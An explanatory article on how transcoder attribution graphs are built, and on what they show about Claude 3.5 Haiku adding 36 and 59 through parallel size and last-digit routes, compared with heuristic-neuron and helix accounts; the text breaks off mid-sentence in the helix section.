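# Parallel pathways and unexplained error terms in transcoder attribution graphs

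## What an attribution graph is and how it is built

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model computes one next word on one prompt. Its nodes stand for the words of the prompt, concepts that become active inside the model, and candidates for the next word. Each arrow has a number showing how much one node directly raises or lowers another. Anthropic published the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it mostly on 18L, a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model then in commercial use.

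Attribution graphs often contain several parallel pathways from prompt to answer. When the model adds two numbers, for example, some features track the rough size of the sum while others determine its last digit, and the answer depends on both. The graphs also contain error nodes, which represent the part of the computation that the method could not break into interpretable pieces. Both the parallel pathways and the error nodes follow from how researchers build the graph, which starts from the structure of the model.

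### The model underneath

Claude 3.5 Haiku and 18L are transformers, like most large language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer updates it twice. First the attention heads bring in information from earlier token positions. Then the MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately, using a large number of simple units called neurons. For one token position at layer $\ell$, leaving out normalization:

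$$x_{mid}^{\ell} = x^{\ell} + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(x^{\ell}), \qquad x^{\ell+1} = x_{mid}^{\ell} + \text{MLP}(x_{mid}^{\ell})$$

Both steps add to the vector without overwriting it, so the residual stream at any point is the starting embedding plus everything that earlier layers wrote. The whole method depends on this sum. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and the model turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

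The method treats the two parts of an attention head differently. The first is a nonlinear computation of the attention pattern, the weights that determine how much information each position receives from each earlier one. The second is a multiplication by the OV (output-value) matrix, which determines what information the head moves between positions.

Tracing a model's computation through its neurons is difficult because single neurons are hard to interpret. Most are polysemantic, meaning each fires for many unrelated concepts. This is probably due to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons. There is also a practical difficulty, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer*. Neurons often have nonzero values, so it is unclear when one should count as active.

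### Transcoders

A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate an MLP layer in more readable units. It takes the MLP's input, passes it through a hidden layer much wider than the input, and predicts the MLP's output. A penalty during training keeps nearly all of the hidden units, called features, at zero on any given token. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly a given input activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output when active.

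In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda tested whether people can interpret transcoder features. They mixed 50 random features from a transcoder for Pythia-410M, a small open model, with 50 from a sparse autoencoder, the older and more common tool for finding features. Without knowing which was which, they found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's. The sample was small and the researchers were the judges, so the result is better evidence that the two tools' features are about equally interpretable than that the transcoder's are more so.

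A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, so it describes what the model represents at one point and leaves the nonlinear MLP between one set of features and the next. The advantage of a transcoder is that its features replace the MLP's nonlinear step, so one feature's output can reach a later feature's encoder through additions and matrix multiplications alone.

In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), features write only to the output of their own layer. Ameisen and colleagues instead used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream that the features at layer $\ell$ read, their activations are

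$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones as they are. The reconstruction of the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ sums over the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training adjusts all layers jointly to minimize the sum of two losses. One measures how badly the reconstruction misses, the other how much feature activity it uses:

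$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2, \qquad L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c\, \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of features per layer, $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings the researchers choose. The tanh function flattens out near 1, so when a strongly active feature grows stronger, it adds little to the penalty. The penalty therefore works roughly like a count of active features. Reducing one of the two losses tends to increase the other. A transcoder limited to a few features per token leaves part of the MLP's output unreconstructed, and the error nodes come from that remainder.

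Writing across layers reduces redundancy. In many models the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, and older information fades unless later layers keep amplifying it. A PLT needs a separate feature for the same concept in each amplifying layer, and all of those copies appear in the graph. A CLT can replace them with one feature, but it has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a PLT, where L is the number of layers in the model. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs at least as good as PLTs for the same training compute. Their largest CLTs had 10 million features for 18L and 30 million for Haiku, with on the order of a hundred active at any token position.

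### The local replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with a trained CLT substituted for its MLPs. The CLT computes its features from each MLP's input, and the summed decoder vectors replace that MLP's output. With the largest CLT for 18L, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded every token that 18L predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. But a replacement model that differs from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer. Small reconstruction errors compound because every layer receives slightly wrong input from the layers before it.

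To explain one answer, the researchers build a local replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt. They run the original model on that prompt, record its internal activations, and make three changes.

1. They substitute the CLT's features for the MLP layers, as before.
2. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at their recorded values. (The denominators are the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it.)
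3. At every layer and token position they add back the missing remainder, $e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$, the true MLP output minus the CLT's reconstruction.

The local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on this prompt. This match isn't evidence that the CLT is good, because even if the transcoder reconstructed nothing, the added remainders would make up the whole difference. The match also doesn't extend to other prompts, because the remainders are constants recorded on this one. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. Only experiments can show whether the local replacement model also reaches its results by the same steps as the original, a property they call mechanistic faithfulness.

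### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model. It has four types of node:

- Output nodes stand for candidate next tokens. The graph includes the likeliest tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. In the cases Ameisen and colleagues studied, fewer than three were enough.
- Feature nodes stand for active features, one for each token position at which the feature is active.
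- Embedding nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt.
- Error nodes hold the remainder $e^{\ell}$ at one layer and token position.

Edges run from embedding, feature and error nodes to feature and output nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges because the method does not explain what produced the remainder they represent, so a chain traced back from the answer stops when it reaches one.

The numbers on the edges have an exact meaning because of the freezing in step 2. The pre-activation $h_t$ of a target feature $t$, its value before the JumpReLU threshold, is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the residual stream it reads. That residual stream is a sum of embeddings, decoder vectors scaled by the activations of earlier features, and error terms. Each of these arrives either straight along the residual stream or through attention heads. An attention head with a frozen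 pattern only multiplies by a fixed matrix, and normalization with a frozen denominator only multiplies by a constant. Doubling the activation of an earlier feature therefore exactly doubles its direct contribution to $h_t$.

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is this direct contribution:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, and $w_{s \to t}$ is what Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight, since no such number is stored anywhere in the original model. It adds up every linear path from the decoder vectors of $s$ to the encoder vector of $t$:

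$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

The Jacobian matrix $J$ describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's position and layer $\ell$ affects the residual stream at the target's position and layer, with MLP outputs, attention patterns and denominators held constant. It can be written as a sum over paths. At each step of a path, the signal either stays in the residual stream unchanged or passes through an attention head, where it is multiplied by that head's attention weight and OV matrix. Edges from embedding and error nodes use the same formula, with the embedding or the error vector in place of the scaled decoder vectors.

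Apart from any bias term, the pre-activation is then the sum of the incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

(*Circuit Tracing* prints $w$ instead of $A$ in this sum, which looks like a slip because its introduction describes a feature's activity as the sum of its input edges.) Suppose a feature with activation 4 has a virtual weight of 0.5 to the target, giving an edge of 2. If a second feature contributes −0.5 and an error node contributes 1, the target's pre-activation is 2.5. If the target's threshold is below that, the target is active at 2.5 and passes on its own contributions. The threshold is the only nonlinearity left in the local replacement model.

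The edges are exact only if the attention patterns stay fixed. They track the information that attention moves between positions, but don't explain why attention moves it there. This limitation is minor on some prompts and severe on others.

A single backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all the incoming edges for one target. The pass starts from the target's encoder vector. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) built graphs for the open Qwen-3 models this way in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They traced back from at most the 7,500 most influential features, and each graph took from a few seconds for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

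Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with an invented acronym. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", 18L continues with "DAG" at a probability of 99%. The graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word feed features that promote its first letter at the right place in the acronym, and these in turn feed features that promote "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it acts mainly through the attention patterns, which the graph cannot show. Even in this simple example, an error node is the third-largest input (0.071) to a feature that promotes acronyms containing "DA", after features for "digital" (0.098) and "analytics" (0.083).

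### Pruning and grouping

A full graph is far too large to look at. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the nodes and edges that matter least to the output. It ignores the sign of every edge and divides each node's incoming edges by their total, which turns them into shares. If 30% of an output node's input comes from feature B, and half of B's input comes from feature A, then A has an influence of 15% on the output by that route. With $M$ for the matrix of all these shares, the total over routes of every length is

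$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

The algorithm weights this total by the probabilities of the output tokens, which gives one influence score per node. By default it keeps the top nodes that together hold about 80% of the influence, and then the edges that hold about 98% of what remains. Typically a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500 are kept. Pruning the nodes therefore removes about a fifth of the influence, in addition to whatever the error nodes leave unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as arbitrary, picked by hand to keep graphs readable without losing important paths. When they switched off each feature in turn on 20 prompts, the influence score predicted the change in the output better than either the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did.

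The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and researchers do the rest of the work manually. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it promotes. Some features respond to particular words in the input, while others promote a particular output and get labels such as "say DAG". Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and take more effort to label.

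The researcher then groups features that seem to play the same role on the prompt into a supernode. In the acronym graph, three features respond to "Digital", each in different spellings and contexts. They are grouped into one supernode because only the word's initial D matters for this prompt and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. The simplified diagrams in the two Anthropic papers consist of supernodes, so a "pathway" in them partly reflects a person's judgement. Ameisen and colleagues call the process somewhat subjective. They also tried clustering features automatically, by decoder vectors and by the pattern of edges, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this manual work.

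Researchers check a graph by changing the relevant features in the original model and observing the effect. Most often they inhibit the features, which means setting them to zero or to a negative multiple of their value.

### Earlier transcoder circuits and the open tools

Much of this method predates the 2025 papers. Dunefsky and colleagues had already traced circuits through per-layer transcoders in GPT-2 small. For two features at the same token position, they computed the earlier feature's contribution to the later one as its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. This is the simplest case of the edge formula above, with no attention between the features. Of the two factors, only the activation depends on the prompt. To find a circuit, they worked backwards from one feature, kept only the strongest contributors at each step, and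 merged the resulting paths into a graph.

Ameisen and colleagues describe their core logic as essentially the same as that of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They add cross-layer features, pruning based on the whole graph instead of one step at a time, an interactive display, and error nodes. Without error nodes, a node's incoming edges sum to the right value only if the transcoder makes no error. The idea of error nodes came from earlier work by Marks and colleagues on circuits of sparse autoencoder features, and an appendix to the transcoder paper had mentioned that they could be added to transcoder circuits too.

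Most people outside Anthropic who want such a graph can use circuit-tracer, an open-source library. According to Anthropic, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it as Anthropic Fellows, mentored by two researchers who co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*. The library computes and prunes the graph, displays it for labelling and grouping, and runs interventions on features. The website Neuronpedia offers the same functions in a browser for two small models, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B. When Hanna and colleagues described the library in November 2025, it handled models of up to 14 billion parameters. Its package page now also lists transcoders for GPT-OSS 20B and for Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

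Most of the models on that list have only per-layer transcoders. Cross-layer transcoders exist for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B and GPT-OSS 20B. Graphs of open models therefore often use a different type of transcoder from the graphs of Haiku and contain more repeated features, and comparisons between the two have to account for this.

Training a CLT is still the step that takes the most compute, and Anthropic has not released its training code. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) provide an open library that trains CLTs, labels their features automatically, and uses circuit-tracer to compute the graphs. They trained a CLT with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, on 300 million tokens of web text, in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains two more libraries, clt-training for the transcoders and attribute for the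 graphs.

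## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by parallel routes

The parallel pathways are easiest to see in two-digit addition. Given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. In the attribution graph, some features represent the sum's rough size and others represent its last digit, and the two groups combine only near the output. The graph supports neither the explanation that the model memorized the answer to every such sum nor the explanation that it uses the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one.

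Ameisen and colleagues traced this graph to demonstrate the method. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) extended the example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and looked for the same features outside arithmetic. The prompt includes the prefix "calc:" because 18L adds much better with it. Haiku doesn't need the prefix, but using the same prompt makes the two models comparable.

### Operand plots

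For small-number addition, researchers can label a feature by testing every case instead of relying on sample texts. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and recorded how active each feature was on the "=" token. An operand plot shows a feature's results as a 100 by 100 grid, with one addend on each axis, so it fully describes when the feature is active within this set of problems.

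The pattern in the plot shows what kind of feature it is:

- Add features have horizontal or vertical stripes, because only one addend matters. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 has stripes at 9, 19, 29 and so on.
- Lookup-table features have single points, patches or a regular grid of points. Each needs one condition on the first addend and another on the second. The feature for 6 plus 9 is active at 6+9, 16+9, 36+59 and every other pair with those last digits.
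- Sum features have diagonal lines, because all the cells with the same sum lie on one diagonal.

Some other features are active on most of the 10,000 prompts, and some mix several patterns. The mixed ones tend to have less influence on the answer.

Features of the same kind differ in precision. Some respond to an exact last digit, others to a fuzzy range from 2 to 50 wide. Many depend on a number's size, or on its remainder after division by 10 or 100. Fewer depend on the remainder after division by 2, 5, 25 or 50. A few respond to how a number is written, such as whether it starts with 51, but they matter little here.

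Two more plots accompany each operand plot. One shows how strongly the feature directly promotes or suppresses each number as an answer, and the other shows how strongly each number's embedding directly activates the feature.

Labels based on ordinary text can miss this structure. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model describe the features of Gemma-2-2B from text examples and then group them into supernodes. On arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found. The procedure also did not use the edges between features or each feature's layer and token position. A person labeling the addition graph has that information, along with the operand plots.

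### From the operands to the answer

Early features at the position of each operand separately represent its last digit, its rough size and the number itself. For 36, these features are labeled "_6", "~30" and "36", where an underscore stands for any digit and "~" means "approximately". One feature for the last digit 6 is active on many tokens that end in 6, and even on "six" and "June". Attention heads then move the information about each operand to the "=" token, where most of the computation takes place.

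| Step | Size of the sum | Last digit of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Operands | ~30, ~59 | _6, _9 |
| Add features | add ~57 | add _9 |
| Lookup-table features | ~36 + ~60, ~40 + ~50 | _6 + _9 |
| Sum features | sum ~92 | sum = _5 |

In the right-hand column, the last digit of 59 activates "add _9". This feature and the last digit of 36 activate "_6 + _9", which activates "sum = _5". In the left-hand column, "add ~57" feeds "~36 + ~60", which feeds "sum ~92". Each number marked "~" is roughly the middle of the range in which a feature is active, so the feature for numbers near 57 is also active for 59. The labels therefore don't have to add up exactly. For example, 36 and 60 make 96, but the next feature stands for sums near 92.

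The two routes meet in a feature labelled "sum = _95", for sums whose last two digits are 95, and in the output. Their effects add, since every feature raises or lowers the logits of the possible answers. Features for a last digit of 5 raise the logits of 5, 15, 25 and so on, past 95, while features for a sum near 92 raise the logits of numbers around 92.

In an invented example, suppose the last-digit features add 4 to the logit of every number that ends in 5. The size features add 6 to the logit of 92, 5 to those of 91 and 93, and one less for each further step, down to zero. Then 95 gets 4 + 3 = 7, 92 gets 6, and 85 gets only 4. The answer 95 wins even though neither set of features alone would rank it above all other numbers. This is why Ameisen and colleagues describe the pathways as interfering constructively. They found that almost no feature represents the full answer until the last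 layers.

### Two routes or three

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al.) divides this graph into three paths, while *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al.) describes an approximate route and an exact one. The papers group the size features differently. *Circuit Tracing* separates a low-precision path from a medium-precision one and classes "~36 + ~60" as medium precision. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* calls the chain through that same feature the low-precision pathway and contrasts it with the features for the last digit.

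Both papers describe the same computation. It has three chains of features but only two results, a size and a last digit, because the low-precision and moderate-precision paths both contribute to an estimate of the sum's size. The line between low and moderate precision is also partly a choice made in drawing the diagram, since features within one supernode vary in precision. The simplest description is therefore a size route and a last-digit route. The name "exact" is slightly misleading for the last-digit route, because that route alone gives the same result for 95 and 15.

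### Why a rough sum and a last digit are enough

Any ten consecutive integers contain exactly one number with each last digit. If the size route narrows the sum to the range from 88 to 97, the last digit settles the rest, because 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. In general, if the sum $s$ is one of the ten numbers from $m$ to $m+9$ and its last digit is $d$, then

$$s = m + \big((d - m) \bmod 10\big)$$

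With $m = 88$ and $d = 5$, the bracket is −83 mod 10, which is 7, and the sum is 95.

A wider range would not work, because a number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties can give anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. Knowing the two tens digits and the last digit of the sum is therefore not enough to choose between them. The choice depends on whether the last digits add up to ten or more, which people learn to track at school by carrying. Here the size route must instead be precise enough to tell 85 from 95. This explains why features such as "~36 + ~60" would be useful alongside coarser ones such as "~40 + ~50".

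If the model picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to its size estimate, an estimate of 92 leads to the correct answer, 95, but an estimate of 89 leads to 85. An error in the size route would then tend to make the answer wrong by exactly ten.

The real features have gradual boundaries rather than a sharp range of ten numbers. The size route still has to favour 95 over 85 and 105 by enough that nothing else in the model reverses the order.

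### Why a lookup step is needed

Ameisen and colleagues show that the model cannot go from the operands to a single feature for their sum in one step, because of what they call the parallelogram constraint.

If a feature's inputs come directly from the two operands $a$ and $b$, its pre-activation has the form

$$f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

where $u(a)$ is the contribution of the first operand, $v(b)$ that of the second, and $c$ a constant. The functions $u$ and $v$ can be as complicated as one likes. All that matters is that the contributions add. (The argument also assumes that attention and normalization treat all the sums alike.) Now take two sums, $x+y$ and $z+w$, and swap their second operands:

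$$f(x, y) + f(z, w) = f(x, w) + f(z, y)$$

Both sides contain the same four contributions and twice the constant, so they are always equal. If both values on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one value on the right must be too. So on an operand plot, a feature active at two opposite corners of a rectangle must also be active at at least one of the other two.

A feature for "sum = 5" would have to be active for 1+4 and 2+3. Swapping the second operands gives 1+3 and 2+4, so the feature would also have to be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The same problem arises for any diagonal line, which is the pattern a sum feature must have.

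A lookup-table feature avoids the problem because the constraint allows a feature to be active on a grid of operand pairs. Suppose a first operand ending in 6 contributes 1, a second operand ending in 9 contributes 1, and the threshold is 1.5. The feature is then active only when the first operand ends in 6 and the second ends in 9. Swapping the second operands of 36+59 and 16+29 gives 36+29 and 16+59, which also activate the feature, so the constraint is satisfied.

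A later feature can then combine several lookup-table features into a sum. Ten ordered pairs of last digits give a sum ending in 5: 0+5, 1+4, 2+3, 3+2, 4+1, 5+0, 6+9, 7+8, 8+7 and 9+6. A feature that receives input from the lookup features for all ten pairs can be active for every sum ending in 5 and for no other. The constraint no longer applies because the lookup features have applied their own thresholds, so their outputs are not simple sums of contributions from the operands.

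The constraint may also explain one use of the add features. Lindsey and colleagues report that the "_6 + _9" feature responds to the two digits in either order. If it received input only from the operands, it would also have to be active for 6+6 or 9+9. One add feature can respond to a 6 in either operand, and another to a 9. A lookup feature that requires both is active for 6+9 and 9+6 but not for 6+6 or 9+9.

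So Haiku, like many people, has memorized the addition table for one-digit numbers. The constraint proves that some intermediate step is necessary, but not that the step must be a table of digit pairs. Other researchers have described addition in language models as a collection of heuristics or a calculation with trigonometric functions.

### What happened when the researchers suppressed features

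To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues inhibited groups of features in Haiku and measured the effect on later features and on the answer. (The text of their paper implies that they multiplied the original values by −1, while the chart of the results gives −2.)

Suppressing "_6" also suppressed the rest of the last-digit route: "_6 + _9", "sum = _5" and "sum = _95". The size route, including "sum ~92", stayed mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98. The researchers point out that the 9 in the tens place is still right, and that 8 is the last digit of 9+9, as if the model had added the remaining last digit to itself.

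By the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should give 92, because 6+6 is 12. Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that readers should be skeptical of such "numerology". Both answers stayed in the nineties, as one would expect if the size route kept working. But the experiments don't provide a rule for which last digit replaces the correct one. Multiplying a feature by a negative number may also do more than erase the 6 or the 9, because it pushes later features in the opposite direction, so there is little reason to expect the remaining digits to behave as they would in an ordinary sum.

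The reverse experiment gave the result expected from the graph. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either operand ("~30" or "~59") weakened the low-precision lookup features and the size estimate, but did not affect the last-digit route.

The researchers also suppressed later features. Suppressing "_6 + _9" spread the model's preference over a range of about five numbers. This suggests that the remaining size information is precise enough to be useful, since any range narrower than ten numbers is enough to identify the sum once the last digit is available. Suppressing "sum = _95" spread the preference over a wider range, which the researchers tentatively attributed to the features for sums near 92.

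### Connections that hold across many sums

The graph for 36+59 contains only the features active on that one prompt. To find out whether they belong to a general method for adding, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt.

The part of an edge that passes through attention heads depends on the prompt, because attention patterns do. The part that travels straight along the residual stream is the source's activation times a fixed number:

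$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},\; W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t} \Big\rangle$$

This is the virtual weight from the previous section with the attention paths left out, so researchers can calculate it without running the model on any prompt. The angle brackets denote a dot product.

Far too many of these weights are large. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every feature has some connection to every other, including features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call these meaningless connections interference. For one 18L feature that promotes names of games, the strongest virtual weights include connections to features for peptides, car design and base 64, a way of encoding data as text. In a sample of 1,000 features from 18L, a significant share of even the largest positive weights joined features never active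 together in about 150 million tokens of text.

One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $i$ is the source, $j$ the target, $a$ their activations, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over many texts. TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. For the games feature, this ranking brings up connections to billiards, sudoku, bingo and other games. However, features that are often active together can rank high even when the weight between them is tiny. The measure also handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active at the same time as its target.

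For addition there is a simpler remedy, which is to keep only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. Most of the remaining connections make sense when one compares the operand plots at either end. In Haiku:

- "add _9" feeds lookup features for other digits, such as "_9 + _9" and "_0 + _9", as well as "_6 + _9".
- "_6 + _9" feeds sum features for 15, 25, 35 and other endings, as well as the one for 95. These probably become active when the size features agree with them.
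- "sum = _5" receives input from other digit pairs, such as 4+1 and 8+7.
- "~36 + ~60" receives input from "add ~62" as well as from "add ~57".

The features in the 36+59 graph are therefore a small part of a larger table that covers many other sums. A graph of a single prompt could not show this, because most of the table is inactive on any given sum. But the weights leave out attention, so they don't show how the operands reach the "=" token.

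18L has the same families of features, but they are less precise. Ameisen and colleagues suggest this may be why it gets 98.6% of these prompts right, while Haiku gets 100%. With just two models to compare, this is only a plausible guess. They also published an interactive map of the virtual weights among all 2,931 features in 18L that are prominent in two-digit addition.

### The same feature in citations and tables

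Lindsey and colleagues found that many of the ordinary texts that activate the "_6 + _9" feature had no plus sign. One was a table of astronomical measurements, in which the model was about to predict the minute an observation period ended. The period had begun at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so minute 45 was a likely end. Another was a table of business costs that rose by about $9,000 a month, where the figure after $26,880 was $35,820.

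The most surprising case was a list of academic references that cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model must next predict the year of publication. If a journal publishes one volume a year, the year is the volume number plus the year before the first volume. For *Polymer* that is 36 + 1959 = 1995, so the two numbers being added again end in 6 and 9. The attribution graph for this prediction contained five features that also appeared in the simple sums. They combined with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0.

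The researchers then intervened on the lookup feature. Suppressing it had only a weak direct effect on the output, but its indirect effect through later sum and output features was strong enough to change the predicted year. When they replaced "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. This is better evidence for the feature's role than the answers of 98 and 91 above, because the researchers substituted a specific feature and could predict the new digit from the addition table. It also counts against the idea that the feature is merely a memorized response to prompts that look like sums.

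The graph does not explain how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition, or how it identifies which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave both questions to future work.

Haiku can also use the result of an addition as an intermediate step. When it completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4+5 have two opposing effects. They directly promote 9, which would be the wrong answer. But together with features for the type of expression, which indicate that a multiplication remains, they also activate later features that use the 9 to reach 27. The same lookup step can therefore serve different calculations, and other features determine how its result is used.

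### The model's account of its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. To check this explanation, they traced the answer 95 in that conversation and found the same input, add, lookup and sum features as in the shorter prompt.

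The explanation is partly right, because the "_6 + _9" feature corresponds to looking up 6+9. But the graph then has features that estimate the size of the whole sum, and nothing that corresponds to adding the carried 1 to the 3 and the 5.

The answer of 98 after suppressing "_6" fits both accounts, since someone who misread the 6 as a 9 and then carried correctly would also get 39+59=98. The effects inside the model are better evidence. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones, but in Haiku the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact when the researchers suppressed the last-digit route. A small carrying mechanism could still be hidden in the graph's error nodes, but carrying is clearly not the main mechanism that the graph and the experiments reveal.

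Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, offers a reason for the mismatch. The model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, who describe carrying. But it learned to produce answers directly in training, without any such description to follow, and developed its own method. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku can add this way without any insight into how it does it.

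## What other methods find inside models that add

Training penalizes a transcoder for every active feature, so the transcoder may split a single computation in the model into separate features. The separate routes in Haiku's addition graph could therefore be partly an artifact of the transcoder. Studies that use other methods can help settle this. Several groups have examined addition in open models through single neurons or the geometry of the residual stream. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides their explanations into those in which models combine many simple rules and those in which models follow a mathematical algorithm.

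### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied single neurons in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using problems with two numbers and one of the four basic operations. To find the components that mattered, they used activation patching, replacing one component's activation with its value from a different problem and measuring how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copied the operands and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model produced the answer. In each of those layers, 200 neurons (about 1.5%) were enough for correct answers.

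Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two operands, a method that Ameisen and colleagues later adopted for features. Many plots had a simple pattern. For example, one neuron was most active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output raised the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons' activations depended on whether an operand was even or fell within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues call each such rule a heuristic.

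A program then classified the neurons by comparing the problems on which each neuron contributed most with the problems each heuristic covers. A neuron counted as implementing a heuristic if the overlap was above 60%. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one heuristic. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had drawn up the list of heuristics after looking at the neurons, and one neuron could match several.

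The ablation experiments, in which the researchers set neurons to zero, are better evidence. Removing all the neurons of one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. The model still answered many problems correctly because other heuristics promoted the right answers. In a second experiment, the researchers chose neurons separately for each problem, from all the heuristics that applied to it. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, far more than removing the same number of randomly chosen important neurons did.

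The problems Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it solved, so a shortage of heuristics didn't cause the errors. However, these neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" whose small contributions add up, rather than a robust algorithm or pure memorization. The size and last-digit features in Haiku fit this description well. The attribution graph adds the connections between heuristics, which the bag description leaves out. Nikankin and colleagues distinguished two kinds of neurons: those that depend on both operands and directly promote results, and those that depend on one operand and supply information to later layers. They did not trace where that information goes. In Haiku's graph, add features feed into sum features, so at least some heuristics build on one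 another.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They tested three models on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They did most of their detailed work on GPT-J, which has the simplest MLP layers.

As a number grows, one part of GPT-J's residual stream at that number's token moves steadily in one direction. Other parts go round in circles and return to the same point whenever the number has grown by 2, 5, 10 or 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 6, 16 and 26 share a point. A circle combined with a steady movement makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use this name for the whole structure:

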